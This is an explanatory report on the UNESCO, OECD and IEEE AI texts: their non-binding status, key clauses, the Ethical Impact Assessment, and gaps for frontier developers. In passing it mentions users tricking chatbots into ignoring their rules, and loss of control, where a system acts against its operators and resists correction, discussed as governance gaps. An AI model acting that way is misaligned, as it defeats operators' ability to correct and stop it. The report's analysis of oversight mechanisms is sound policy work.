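# UNESCO, OECD and IEEE AI principles and standards: what they say, how they influence frontier AI developers, and where enforcement is missing

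## What are these three sets of texts, and what does "non-binding" mean?

UNESCO, the OECD and the IEEE have each published voluntary texts on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich states that work together on economic policy, published the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly known as the OECD AI Principles. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published a long guide called *Ethically Aligned Design* and a series of technical standards. A technical standard sets requirements or recommended practice for a product or process, as agreed within a standards body.

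All three sets of texts are soft law, meaning written and agreed rules or expectations that no court can enforce on their own. A court can enforce a statute or contract that repeats a soft-law rule word for word, but it is then enforcing the statute or contract. "Non-binding" also means something slightly different for each of the three bodies, depending on who agreed to the text and what they promised.

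### UNESCO

UNESCO had 194 member states in July 2025, nearly every country in the world (Michigan Public, 2025). They meet every two years in a General Conference, where each state has one vote. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the Conference can send its members either a convention, which needs a two-thirds majority, or a recommendation, which needs only a simple majority. A convention binds the states that ratify it. For AI, the Conference chose the non-binding form from the start, asking the Director-General in 2019 to prepare a text "in the form of a recommendation".

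UNESCO asks member states to apply the text "on a voluntary basis", including through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". A state may therefore choose not to apply it, though UNESCO plainly has legislation in mind for those that do. Only the substance is voluntary, because UNESCO's Constitution imposes procedural legal duties. Every member must put each recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the session, and report on what it has done. Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, an outside reading, goes further and holds that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO's recommendations on education, even though these are non-binding.

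UNESCO addresses its text mainly to states, both as users and builders of AI and as the authorities that write the rules for others. It also offers "ethical guidance to all AI actors", public and private. UNESCO defines an AI actor as anyone involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle, which runs from research through trade and financing to the system's termination. Its examples include researchers, companies and end-users, so the term covers both a company that trains a large model and a student who uses it for homework.

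The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, was not a member of UNESCO when the Conference adopted the Recommendation. It had withdrawn in 2017 and returned in 2023, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). By then, the one-year period for putting the text before national authorities had ended. In July 2025 the US gave notice that it would withdraw again, and the State Department said that the country would remain a full member until 31 December 2026, as Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported. After that date, the government best placed to turn the guidance into rules for American companies will no longer be among the member states to which UNESCO addresses the text. The companies themselves will still fall under "all AI actors", a phrase with no membership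 condition.

### The OECD

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) similarly lets the organisation either take decisions, which bind its members, or make recommendations. Both normally require the agreement of all members, and neither applies to a member that abstains. At UNESCO, by contrast, a majority can adopt a recommendation over the objections of the rest.

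OECD recommendations are "not legally binding". The OECD describes them as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". An adherent is a state, or the EU, that has signed up to the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. In May 2019 there were 42 adherents: the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become full members. When Saudi Arabia signed up in June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten non-member states, which with the 38 members makes 48.

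China is not an OECD member and was not among the original 42 adherents. It does belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. That is a weaker commitment than adherence, but it includes a country with several leading AI companies.

Adherence can have a practical use even without legal force. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that partnered with the OECD in 2024, admits only countries that adhere to the Recommendation. Its page *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists adherence as one of three conditions for new members; another is paying annual dues of €20,000.

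The OECD addresses companies more directly than UNESCO does. The first half of its text recommends the principles to adherents and "calls on all AI actors" to promote and implement them "according to their respective roles". The second half addresses only governments. The OECD defines an AI actor as any person or organisation with an active part in the AI system lifecycle, from planning and building a system to running, monitoring and retiring it. This includes deployers and operators. But only governments adhere to the text. A government that does so makes a political commitment for itself, not for the companies in its territory.

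### The IEEE

The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page describes the IEEE as "the world's largest technical professional organization". The IEEE is a public charity, and its authority over engineers rests on its reputation and the usefulness of its documents. Its Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs the standards work.

An IEEE standard starts as a project authorisation request. If the board approves the request, a working group drafts the text, which takes from six months to more than three years according to a process overview from IEEE SA (2022). A ballot follows, lasting from six months to more than a year. The board then votes on approval, and an approved standard stays active for ten years unless a revision replaces it. Some working groups are made up of individuals, and others of "entities" such as companies, universities and government bodies.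 Each entity has one vote, and a group needs at least three entities. A company that builds AI can therefore help write the standard for its own products. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the supervising committee is to watch for dominance by any single interest, individual or organisation.

In the front matter of its standards, IEEE describes their use as "wholly voluntary". It also states that it does not independently test or verify what its volunteers have written, and it disclaims liability for damage. An IEEE standard therefore binds nobody on publication. It becomes binding on an organisation when the organisation adopts it and claims to conform, a customer writes it into a contract, or a regulator requires it. IEEE writes mainly for the engineers who design a system and the organisations that employ them, and secondarily for governments.

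### Principles, standards, certificates and laws

People use "principle", "standard" and "certification" loosely, which can benefit a company because "we follow the OECD principles" sounds much like "an assessor has certified us". In a hypothetical example about record-keeping, a principle might be that developers should be able to account for what their systems do. A standard would turn this into a requirement that an outsider can check, such as keeping a log of every change to a model for five years. Either the developer or an outside body can do the checking, which is called conformity assessment. Certification is a written statement, usually from an outside body, that the log exists and meets the standard. A law would make the log compulsory, name an authority to enforce it and set a penalty. Without such a law, a court could not act against a developer that keeps no log and never promised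 to keep one.

IEEE SA uses "shall" for a requirement "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard", with no deviation permitted, and "should" for a recommendation. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. An engineer who never claims to conform can ignore even the "shall" requirements without violating the standard.

IEEE documents are also graded by the verbs they use. IEEE SA reserves the name "standard", in the narrow sense, for documents with mandatory requirements. A "recommended practice" sets out the procedures that the IEEE prefers and normally uses "should", while a "guide" suggests alternatives without clearly recommending one. People outside the field tend to call all of them IEEE standards. IEEE 2863, the newest document with a bearing on AI companies as organisations, is a recommended practice. The page for IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended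 Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes activities that an organisation developing or using AI "should follow". A company could adopt it in good faith, skip much of it, and still defensibly claim to have taken it into account. The OECD's principles also use "should" throughout, but don't define it.

Certification is a separate service. According to its page *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, IEEE SA offers a certificate and mark called CertifAIEd and trains the assessors who examine AI systems for it. The assessors apply the programme's own ethics criteria, so the mark alone does not show that a product conforms to a particular numbered standard. IEEE SA's rules allow a standard to include a general requirement for independent assessment on grounds of health, safety or environmental protection, but not to dictate which assessor to use.

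### Timeline

| Date | Event | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IEEE publishes the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* | Discussion document |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Council adopts the AI Principles | Recommendation to states, with a call on AI actors |
| 2021 | IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns during system design | Standard |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO's General Conference adopts the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Recommendation to states, with guidance for AI actors |
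| 8 November 2023 | OECD Council revises its definition of an AI system | Revision |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD Council revises the principles themselves | Revision |
| 2024 | IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design of autonomous systems | Standard |
| 4 June 2026 | IEEE SA's board approves IEEE 2863, on how organisations govern AI | Recommended practice |

### Why frontier AI strains general texts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer count as frontier AI.

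The three bodies wrote for a much wider audience than frontier AI developers. Their texts also have to suit a hospital that buys a scheduling tool, a ministry that screens benefit claims and a start-up with four employees, so they are unlikely to contain many expectations specific to the few companies training the largest models. The OECD's phrase about "respective roles" leaves room to expect more of those companies, but it does not specify how much more or who decides.

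Frontier models are also hard to assess for safety because they have no single purpose. An assessor checking a scheduling tool can start from what the tool is for, but the same frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and carries out tasks on the web, and customers find uses that the developer never listed.

Frontier developers also use their newest models heavily for internal programming and research before any customer sees them. Both intergovernmental texts cover this period, since UNESCO's life cycle starts with research and the OECD's with planning and design. But in practice, much of the pressure to follow a voluntary text comes from customers, journalists and regulators, who can see a product and complain about it but cannot see an unreleased model.

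AI also changes faster than these texts do. IEEE SA authorised the 2863 project on 13 February 2020, some months before OpenAI released GPT-3, and the approvals list of IEEE SA (2026) includes the document among its new standards more than six years later. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation a year before ChatGPT came out. Frontier developers now release new models months apart, while the OECD's committee need not report on its text again until 2029, five years after the last revision.

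A general text can survive this pace better than a detailed one, and the OECD wanted its standard to be "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Even so, the OECD Council had to revise the text twice within five years, starting with its definition of an AI system.

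## What does the UNESCO Recommendation ask of states and developers?

Of the Recommendation's 141 numbered paragraphs, about twenty bear directly on a company that trains frontier models.

### Drafting and scope

UNESCO's Director-General convened an expert group in March 2020. The group had a first version of the Recommendation by early May, and a consultation over the summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), went to member states that September.

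The text that the General Conference adopted a year later is softer than the draft in several places. It recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", a phrase the draft did not contain. It covers ethical issues related to AI only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", a limit that was also missing from the draft. It removes "large technology companies" from the examples of AI actors but keeps "business enterprises". In the list of ethical issues, it drops "weaponization" and adds "dual use" and "security and policing". The experts had also wanted AI strategies that were "not guided only by national and commercial interests", but the member states agreed to national strategies "guided by ethical principles". These changes came after governments received the draft, though the two texts don't show which government asked for which change.

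UNESCO's mandate gives it little standing on national security, which includes some of the most serious concerns about frontier AI models, such as that they could help someone build biological weapons.

UNESCO declines to define AI, reasoning that any definition "would need to change over time". Paragraph 2 instead describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This description covers frontier models and, unlike the OECD's definition, has needed no revision. But it also covers spam filters, and because it doesn't distinguish ordinary systems from the most capable ones, no extra duties begin at any level of capability.

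### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO starts from four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete:

- proportionality and do no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
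- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance

The Recommendation then sets out actions, mainly for governments, in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

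Paragraph 11 leaves conflicts between principles to a "contextual assessment". With frontier models, transparency constantly conflicts with safety and security, because a developer that publishes everything about how it built and tested a model may help people who want to copy or misuse it. Paragraph 38 accepts that transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security, but it contains no test for telling a real security reason from a commercial one.

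### Proportionality and safety

Under paragraph 25, nothing in an AI system's life cycle should "exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims". Paragraph 26 adds three conditions for choosing an AI method: it should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect UNESCO's foundational values, and be suited to its context and based on rigorous science. A hospital buying a scheduling tool can meet the first condition by stating that it wants to reduce missed appointments. A frontier developer has more trouble because it trains a model before it knows most of the uses. It can name a broad aim such as "useful assistance", but almost any amount of training would be proportionate to that.

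The same paragraph rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. It also states that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or have effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. This rule suits AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. For example, a person should approve before an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records. But UNESCO gives no test for what counts as difficult to reverse. An agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and the developer or the customer has to choose which ones need a person's approval.

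The clause does not limit some irreversible decisions. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), it cannot take them back. People already make the decision to publish, so it meets the requirement for human determination even if they make it carelessly.

Paragraph 27, on safety and security, is two sentences long. The first calls on those involved to avoid, prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack throughout the AI life cycle. The second proposes to do this through "privacy-protective data access frameworks" that improve the training and validation of models. Better data would help with a diagnostic model that misreads scans of patients unlike those in its training data. It does little about a model that gives accurate instructions for something dangerous, because that harm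 doesn't come from a model error.

### Responsibility and human control

Under paragraph 35, member states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for every stage of an AI system's life cycle can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts", but the decision to do so remains theirs, and "as a rule" they should not cede life-and-death decisions. UNESCO's definition of human oversight includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals.

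Under paragraph 68, states writing liability rules should not give AI systems legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in their own name, as a company does. Without this rule, a developer might one day try to escape responsibility by arguing that its model owed the damages instead of the company.

These clauses establish that a human must answer for a frontier model, but not who. If a bank builds a loan adviser on a developer's model and the adviser misleads customers, both companies are AI actors, and under paragraph 42 each carries responsibility "corresponding to their role". National law has to divide that responsibility between them. The clauses also deal more with who answers for a system than with whether anyone can stop it.

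### Assessment, testing and audit

The Recommendation's provisions on impact assessment, due diligence and monitoring come closest to what people now expect of frontier developers. States should introduce frameworks for impact assessment (paragraph 50). Both states and companies should develop due diligence, a standing process to identify, prevent and account for effects on human rights (paragraph 51), and should monitor all phases of an AI system's life cycle (paragraph 52).

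The most concrete duty, in paragraph 51, is that AI actors should broadly test systems "identified as potential risks to human rights" before releasing them on the market, in real-world conditions if needed. A frontier developer that tests a model before launch is doing roughly this. But the clause doesn't specify who identifies these systems, so a developer can decide that its own model poses no such risk. Testing is also due only before market release, and by then a developer may have used the model internally for months. Monitoring under paragraph 52 would cover those months, but it is a weaker demand than testing beforehand.

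In paragraph 53, UNESCO asks governments for a regulatory framework, "particularly for public authorities", that provides for external review and for assessments that are open to the public "where appropriate". This applies more directly to a ministry's benefits system than to a private laboratory. Paragraph 43 covers audit and whistle-blower protection more generally. The whistle-blower clause may be the more valuable of the two for frontier AI, since employees are often the only people who know how an unreleased model behaved in testing. UNESCO doesn't specify what protection they should have or against whom.

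Under paragraph 56, states should "consider" certification, with different levels of audit, regular monitoring and re-certification if necessary. Certification should not burden small firms or hinder innovation. The Recommendation is more ambitious in paragraph 64, where it calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge systems objectively and determine how far they comply. Regulating frontier AI would require something close to this. UNESCO sets no levels itself and leaves the work to states, international organisations and "other relevant bodies", with no deadline.

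### Redress, exports and other duties

When an AI system causes harm, states should investigate and provide redress through "strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions" (paragraph 55). Companies should also offer remedies. The same paragraph asks states to work with researchers to investigate and prevent "potentially malicious uses". This is the closest UNESCO comes to addressing the deliberate misuse of a capable model.

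Under paragraph 120, a company from a country that has adopted ethical standards on AI should follow them when it sells or develops systems in a country that has none. How much this asks of an American developer depends on what counts as an ethical standard at home. The OECD Principles, which the United States has signed up to, would seem to qualify, but they are voluntary. The same paragraph deals with monopolies and asks states to prevent the abuse of dominant positions in data, research and technology. The frontier AI market is an obvious place to apply this, because it has only a handful of developers.

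A few scattered provisions concern the same companies. States should ensure that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system (paragraph 127), and should examine how AI affects the owners of works used in training (paragraph 99). Paragraph 86, which has the strongest wording, calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards can justify its use, and where neither is possible "the precautionary principle must be favoured". Applied to frontier models, that would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the sentence is in the chapter on the environment, next to advice about saving energy, so a developer could fairly argue that it was not meant to decide whether a model is safe to release. A critic could respond that paragraph 140 requires the whole text to be read together.

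### The Ethical Impact Assessment, step by step

Paragraphs 49 and 131 commit UNESCO to developing a method for assessing AI systems and a separate one for assessing whether countries are ready to govern them. The first is UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire written mainly for government officials who buy AI systems. Developers can use it too, and UNESCO expects buyers to pass any questions they cannot answer to suppliers. A buyer might include these questions in the tender documents and consider the answers when choosing a supplier.

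The team begins with scoping, in which it describes the system, its aim, its users and its sector, and whether people can opt out of its output or challenge it. It then has to justify using AI and say whether it considered a simpler method or one without an algorithm. It checks for social scoring, mass surveillance, irreversible effects and effects on fundamental rights, and should not continue with a project that the Recommendation rules out. It also names who has the final say in the project, considers which perspectives it lacks, and plans how to consult the people the system will affect.

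The next seven sections are based on the principles: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and awareness. Each has questions about procedure. In the safety section, for example, the team explains how it would detect tampering with the training data. In the accountability section, it states who audits the system, how often, and whether the auditors have conflicts of interest.

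Each section ends with two tables, for good and bad effects. For a bad effect the team rates four things:

- its gravity, from moderate or minor to catastrophic
- its scope, meaning who suffers it and for how long, up to "intergenerational"
- how far anyone could repair it
- its likelihood, from low to very high

The team then writes down how existing safeguards reduce the harm, what more it will do, and which extreme cases would warrant stopping the system at once.

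The assessment produces a completed document. Its ratings aren't combined into an overall score, and there is no pass mark. UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish the document and wants teams to revisit it regularly after deployment. It can still be useful to a buyer, because the written answers can go into a contract.

### Applying it to a general-purpose model

UNESCO partly anticipated general-purpose systems, since its form lets a team select "general purpose" as both the sector and the business function. The questions that follow cause problems for these systems. For example, two teams might fill in the form, one for a hospital scheduling tool and one for a frontier model.

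| Question (shortened) | Scheduling tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What problem does the system address? | Missed appointments | Whatever each customer brings |
| Did you consider options without an algorithm? | Yes, more booking staff | There is no single task to compare |
| Could others adapt it for mass surveillance? | Hardly | Yes, for instance to sort intercepted messages |
| Which groups will it affect most? | Patients and clerks | Much of the public, including non-users |
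| Did you test it before use? | Yes, on last year's bookings | Yes, on a small sample of possible uses |
| Can it make decisions that those in charge lack the competence to critique? | No | In some specialist fields, yes |

The last question fits a frontier model well, arguably better than it fits the tools officials usually buy. The others either have no answer or have one too broad to tell a reader much. The question about testing is also so open that a developer that spent months looking for dangerous capabilities and one that ran a few benchmarks could both write "yes". Their responses would differ only in the space for elaboration.

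Elsewhere, the form treats the frontier model as a component supplied by another company. UNESCO asks whether the system builds on "an off-the-shelf model (e.g., BERT, ChatGPT, etc.)" and provides a table for listing such dependencies and their risks. The sample entry is a pre-trained language component that reproduces biases "not within control of this project". This describes the buyer's position accurately, but it leaves the buyer to record the risk. The developer, which could reduce the risk, has no form to fill in unless the buyer has enough bargaining power to require one.

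The ratings also give little guidance on unlikely but disastrous events, which account for much of the concern about frontier AI. A team would rate such an event "catastrophic" and its likelihood "low", but there is no rule for deciding whether to proceed. UNESCO suggests judging likelihood by the motives of users and developers, national law, and how well users understand AI. The list, which UNESCO presents as incomplete, does not include the model's capabilities.

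### What is missing for frontier AI

Frontier developers' safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, focus on matters that the Recommendation barely addresses.

The Recommendation's clearest omission is capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add protections or hold a model back. UNESCO bases duties on risks to human rights and on the context in which a system is used, but a model can cross a dangerous threshold before anyone has put it to use. For the same reason, the Recommendation doesn't specifically call for tests for dangerous capabilities. The testing clause in paragraph 51 is broad enough to include them, since using a weapon to kill people violates their rights, but a developer could comply without running any.

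Neither document mentions the theft of model weights, which would let someone use the model without its owner's monitoring or usage rules. "Vulnerabilities to attack" in paragraph 27 of the Recommendation could cover this on a generous reading. But the main types of attack listed in the assessment are corrupting the training data, manipulating the model's input, and working out whose data went into training, none of which involves taking the model itself.

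The Recommendation also omits loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. Paragraph 36 covers only cases in which people choose to cede control.

The text's age and UNESCO's priorities partly explain this. In the foreword to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), Lidia Arthur Brito, an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, declares that the "era of abstract safety debates" about AI is over and calls for concrete mechanisms. The study argues that many of the most immediate harms come from companies across the wider economy that deploy AI, while public attention goes to frontier developers. This is a defensible view of where most people encounter AI today, but it is less useful for addressing risks that begin with the developer. The safety debate also continues elsewhere in the UN. In November 2026, the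 UN chief urged countries to set up AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### The reply: a frame for national law

UNESCO's defenders can answer that these objections misunderstand the Recommendation's purpose. Its first stated objective is to guide states "in the formulation of their legislation". Paragraph 69 describes how norms can develop into best practices and then into laws, with trial rules and regular reviews. In a flyer about the Recommendation, UNESCO presents the impact assessment as a way to address what rules cannot cover, since no lawmaker could write a rule for everything AI does and still leave room for new ideas. A threshold written in 2021 would have been based on that year's models, so on this view it is better to agree on lasting commitments internationally and let legislators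 set the numerical thresholds.

This argument holds for technical detail, but less well for whole subjects. A legislator who followed the Recommendation faithfully would produce a law with impact assessments, audits, redress and human responsibility, but could still leave out dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, because nothing in the Recommendation would prompt the legislator to cover them. Legislators who did deal with powerful general-purpose models had to go further. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves describe the EU's additional obligations for such models, including adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave), incident reporting and strong cybersecurity.

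### Who has used it

States have used the Recommendation mostly as a model for strategies. More than 70 countries are implementing it, according to a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Nigeria explicitly drew on it for its September 2025 national AI strategy, and the study lists strategies from Kenya and Ghana and a digital blueprint from Mauritius as similar cases. In Uruguay, businesses launched a national AI ethics council aligned with the text, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council*. Few other AI texts have this reach, but none of these five countries is home to a leading frontier developer, and a strategy falls short of an enforceable rule.

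Universities and research bodies in the United Nations University's AI network also pledge to follow the UNESCO Recommendation's values and principles in their AI work, according to *UNU Global AI Network*.

UNESCO's main achievement with companies is a pledge to "integrate the values and principles" of the Recommendation when designing and deploying AI (quoted in UN News' *World News in Brief*). Eight organisations signed it in Slovenia on 6 February 2024 (STA, *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI at Brdo forum*, 2024): Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and the mobile operators' association GSMA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

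According to UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, the companies should carry out due diligence to meet safety standards, and act in time to prevent or remedy the harms they find. Testing before release is "essential", and because systems on the market keep changing, the companies should also develop ways to assess risks after deployment. This later assessment goes beyond paragraph 51 and suits frontier models. UNESCO writes that the agreement "compels" the companies to help guarantee human rights, but the release mentions no deadline, reporting duty or penalty, so "compels" overstates what the agreement can do.

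UNESCO also runs a Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and Telefónica co-chair. Quanam, a company that has written about the council's Uruguayan chapter, lists Salesforce, Lenovo, the bakery group Grupo Bimbo and the telecoms operator Telstra among the members. One of the council's tasks is to help design and implement the Ethical Impact Assessment. Involving companies makes sense because they know things about their systems that officials don't, but it also lets them help write the questions used to assess them.

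The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from a 2026 study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which examined 2,972 large companies in 11 sectors. A language model searched each company's public documents and filled in an answer only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct and add to their entries.

About 13% of the companies publicly claimed to follow a named framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% the standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC. The researchers also looked for the Recommendation, but it was not among the three most cited frameworks, so roughly 40 companies at most cited it.

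The practices that the Recommendation calls for were also rarely reported. Some 72% of companies reported no impact assessment of AI, and only 7% reported one on human rights. Just over 12% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees their AI systems, and 15% said that they could trace a system's ethical effects to someone responsible. Thomson Reuters, summarising the study, writes that the 72% "conduct" no assessments, but the method cannot establish this because a company may assess its systems and keep the results private. The sample also consists largely of companies that use AI in other lines of business, so the results are limited evidence about frontier developers in particular. The study is a fairly direct measure of how many large companies publicly tie themselves to UNESCO's text, and that number is small. The researchers concluded that companies are much more likely to follow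 a framework when a law backs it.

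## What do the OECD AI Principles say?

The OECD Recommendation starts by defining AI, which UNESCO declined to do. It then sets out five principles for AI actors and five recommendations to governments. The whole text is about four pages long.

### The definition of an AI system

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. These outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. *What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's policy site, explains the phrases in the definition that matter most for frontier models.

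Under the OECD's current definition, an AI system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". A game-playing program has an explicit objective because its developer wrote it into the code. A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights has the implicit objective of avoiding accidents, which the designer had in mind but the rule doesn't mention. In a large language model, the objectives are implicit in the training data, and the OECD accepts that the engineer may not know what they are. The 2019 definition covered only "human-defined" objectives. That term has been removed, so a developer can no longer argue that a model falls outside the definition because it pursues a goal nobody gave it. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who started its development, but accepts that some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

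Engineers mostly use "infers" for the moment when a finished model turns a prompt into an answer. The OECD also applies it to the build phase, when training derives a model from data, so a system can meet the definition before any customer has used it. Whoever builds a model is an AI actor, because model building is a phase of the AI system lifecycle. A developer would therefore gain little by objecting that a bare model is only a component of a system, although the OECD does describe it that way.

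Under the definition, systems also vary in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", but neither property is required for a system to count as AI. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated something to it. An adaptive system can keep changing after release, as speech recognition does when it adjusts to one person's voice. The OECD warns that such changes may invalidate safety assurances given at deployment.

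The OECD's definition of an AI system is very broad and sets no capability threshold. The OECD expects those who apply it to add their own criteria. Lawmakers have found the definition easy to borrow, including for the EU's AI Act.

### The five principles

The principles cover:

- 1.1: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- 1.2: the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
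- 1.3: transparency and explainability
- 1.4: robustness, security and safety
- 1.5: accountability

Principle 1.1 applies to all "stakeholders", including people who are only affected by AI, and encourages them to pursue good outcomes such as less inequality and environmental protection. It would be hard to show that a developer had breached it. Principles 1.2 to 1.5 contain the clauses relevant to frontier models.

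#### Misuse and human oversight (1.2b)

The OECD principles say AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", and that these should also address risks from intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. A frontier developer could comply by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring for accounts that keep making them. The OECD makes the companies and people who build and run the systems responsible for this, whereas UNESCO's nearest equivalent asks states to work with researchers on malicious uses.

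The phrase "outside of intended purpose" suits a scheduling tool better than a general-purpose model, whose developer may intend almost any lawful use. The references to misuse are more helpful, because a developer can list what it does not want its model to do even when it cannot list everything the model is for.

#### Capabilities and limitations (1.3)

AI actors should provide "meaningful information" so that people have a general understanding of AI systems, including "their capabilities and limitations", and know when they are dealing with one. The information should also help those affected understand an output and let those harmed by an output challenge it.

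The words about capabilities are the most useful part for frontier AI. If a developer's tests show that a model can find security holes in software, a description of the model that omits this capability would be hard to call meaningful. But the OECD doesn't specify how much detail to give, or whether to publish it before or after release. A developer could also withhold the finding from the public on security grounds and argue that this was "appropriate to the context".

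The 2024 revision widened and weakened this principle. The 2019 text called for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision only for people the decision had harmed. The current text extends this to everyone affected and adds the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". Developers often cannot explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so the feasibility condition excuses them in many cases.

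#### Safety and the ability to intervene (1.4a and 1.4b)

Under Principle 1.4a, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. They should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", even under "foreseeable use or misuse". Users have been tricking chatbots into ignoring their rules for years, so a developer can't plausibly call such misuse unforeseeable. The clause doesn't specify who should make systems safe, but Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles.

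Clause 1.4b, added in 2024, calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's (2024) report to its Council on how the Recommendation was working linked the proposed clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The clause does not use the phrase "losing control", and UNESCO's text has no equivalent clause.

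The clause is easiest to apply to a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw that model but cannot withdraw published weights. A strict reading would rule out publishing the weights of a model that might need to be stopped. But the clause also includes the words "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that such mechanisms are not appropriate for open models. The OECD (2024) omitted those words from its press release, which refers to "robust mechanisms and safeguards".

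#### Records and risk management (1.5b and 1.5c)

Under the OECD principles, AI actors should ensure "traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries. For a frontier model, this would mean keeping records of what went into training, which tests the developer ran and who approved the release. The OECD doesn't specify who may inquire or how long to keep the records.

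Clause 1.5c calls for systematic risk management in "each phase of the AI system lifecycle on an ongoing basis". A developer that first considers risks when a model is ready to launch has already missed four phases: planning, data collection, building and testing. Clause 1.5c applies from an earlier stage than UNESCO's testing clause, which applies before a system goes on the market.

The same clause encourages AI actors to work with their suppliers and users on risks. According to the OECD, these partners may include hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. A chip maker or an investor in a frontier developer could therefore help manage the risks of its models, though the Recommendation doesn't specify how much. The listed risks are harmful bias and risks to human rights (including safety, security and privacy) and to labour and intellectual property rights.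 The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to include them under safety or security.

### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the Recommendation is mostly about helping AI develop. Governments should invest in research, including open-source tools and open datasets (2.1), and promote access to data, computing power and networks (2.2). They should prepare workers for change and support those who lose their jobs (2.4).

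The principles address regulation mainly in 2.3, under which governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their rules and assessment mechanisms to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Governments should also consider controlled environments for testing AI systems, and favour rules that set outcomes over rules that prescribe methods. Under 2.5, they should cooperate internationally, promote global technical standards and develop comparable indicators to measure progress.

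None of the OECD's five recommendations to governments includes licensing frontier developers, inspecting them or setting up an authority to check whether they follow the principles. A government can do all or none of this and remain consistent with the Recommendation.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD Council changed only the definition of an AI system in November 2023, because the committee in charge saw a chance to update it before the full five-year review. The other revisions followed in May 2024, based on the report to Council. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was the main reason for both updates.

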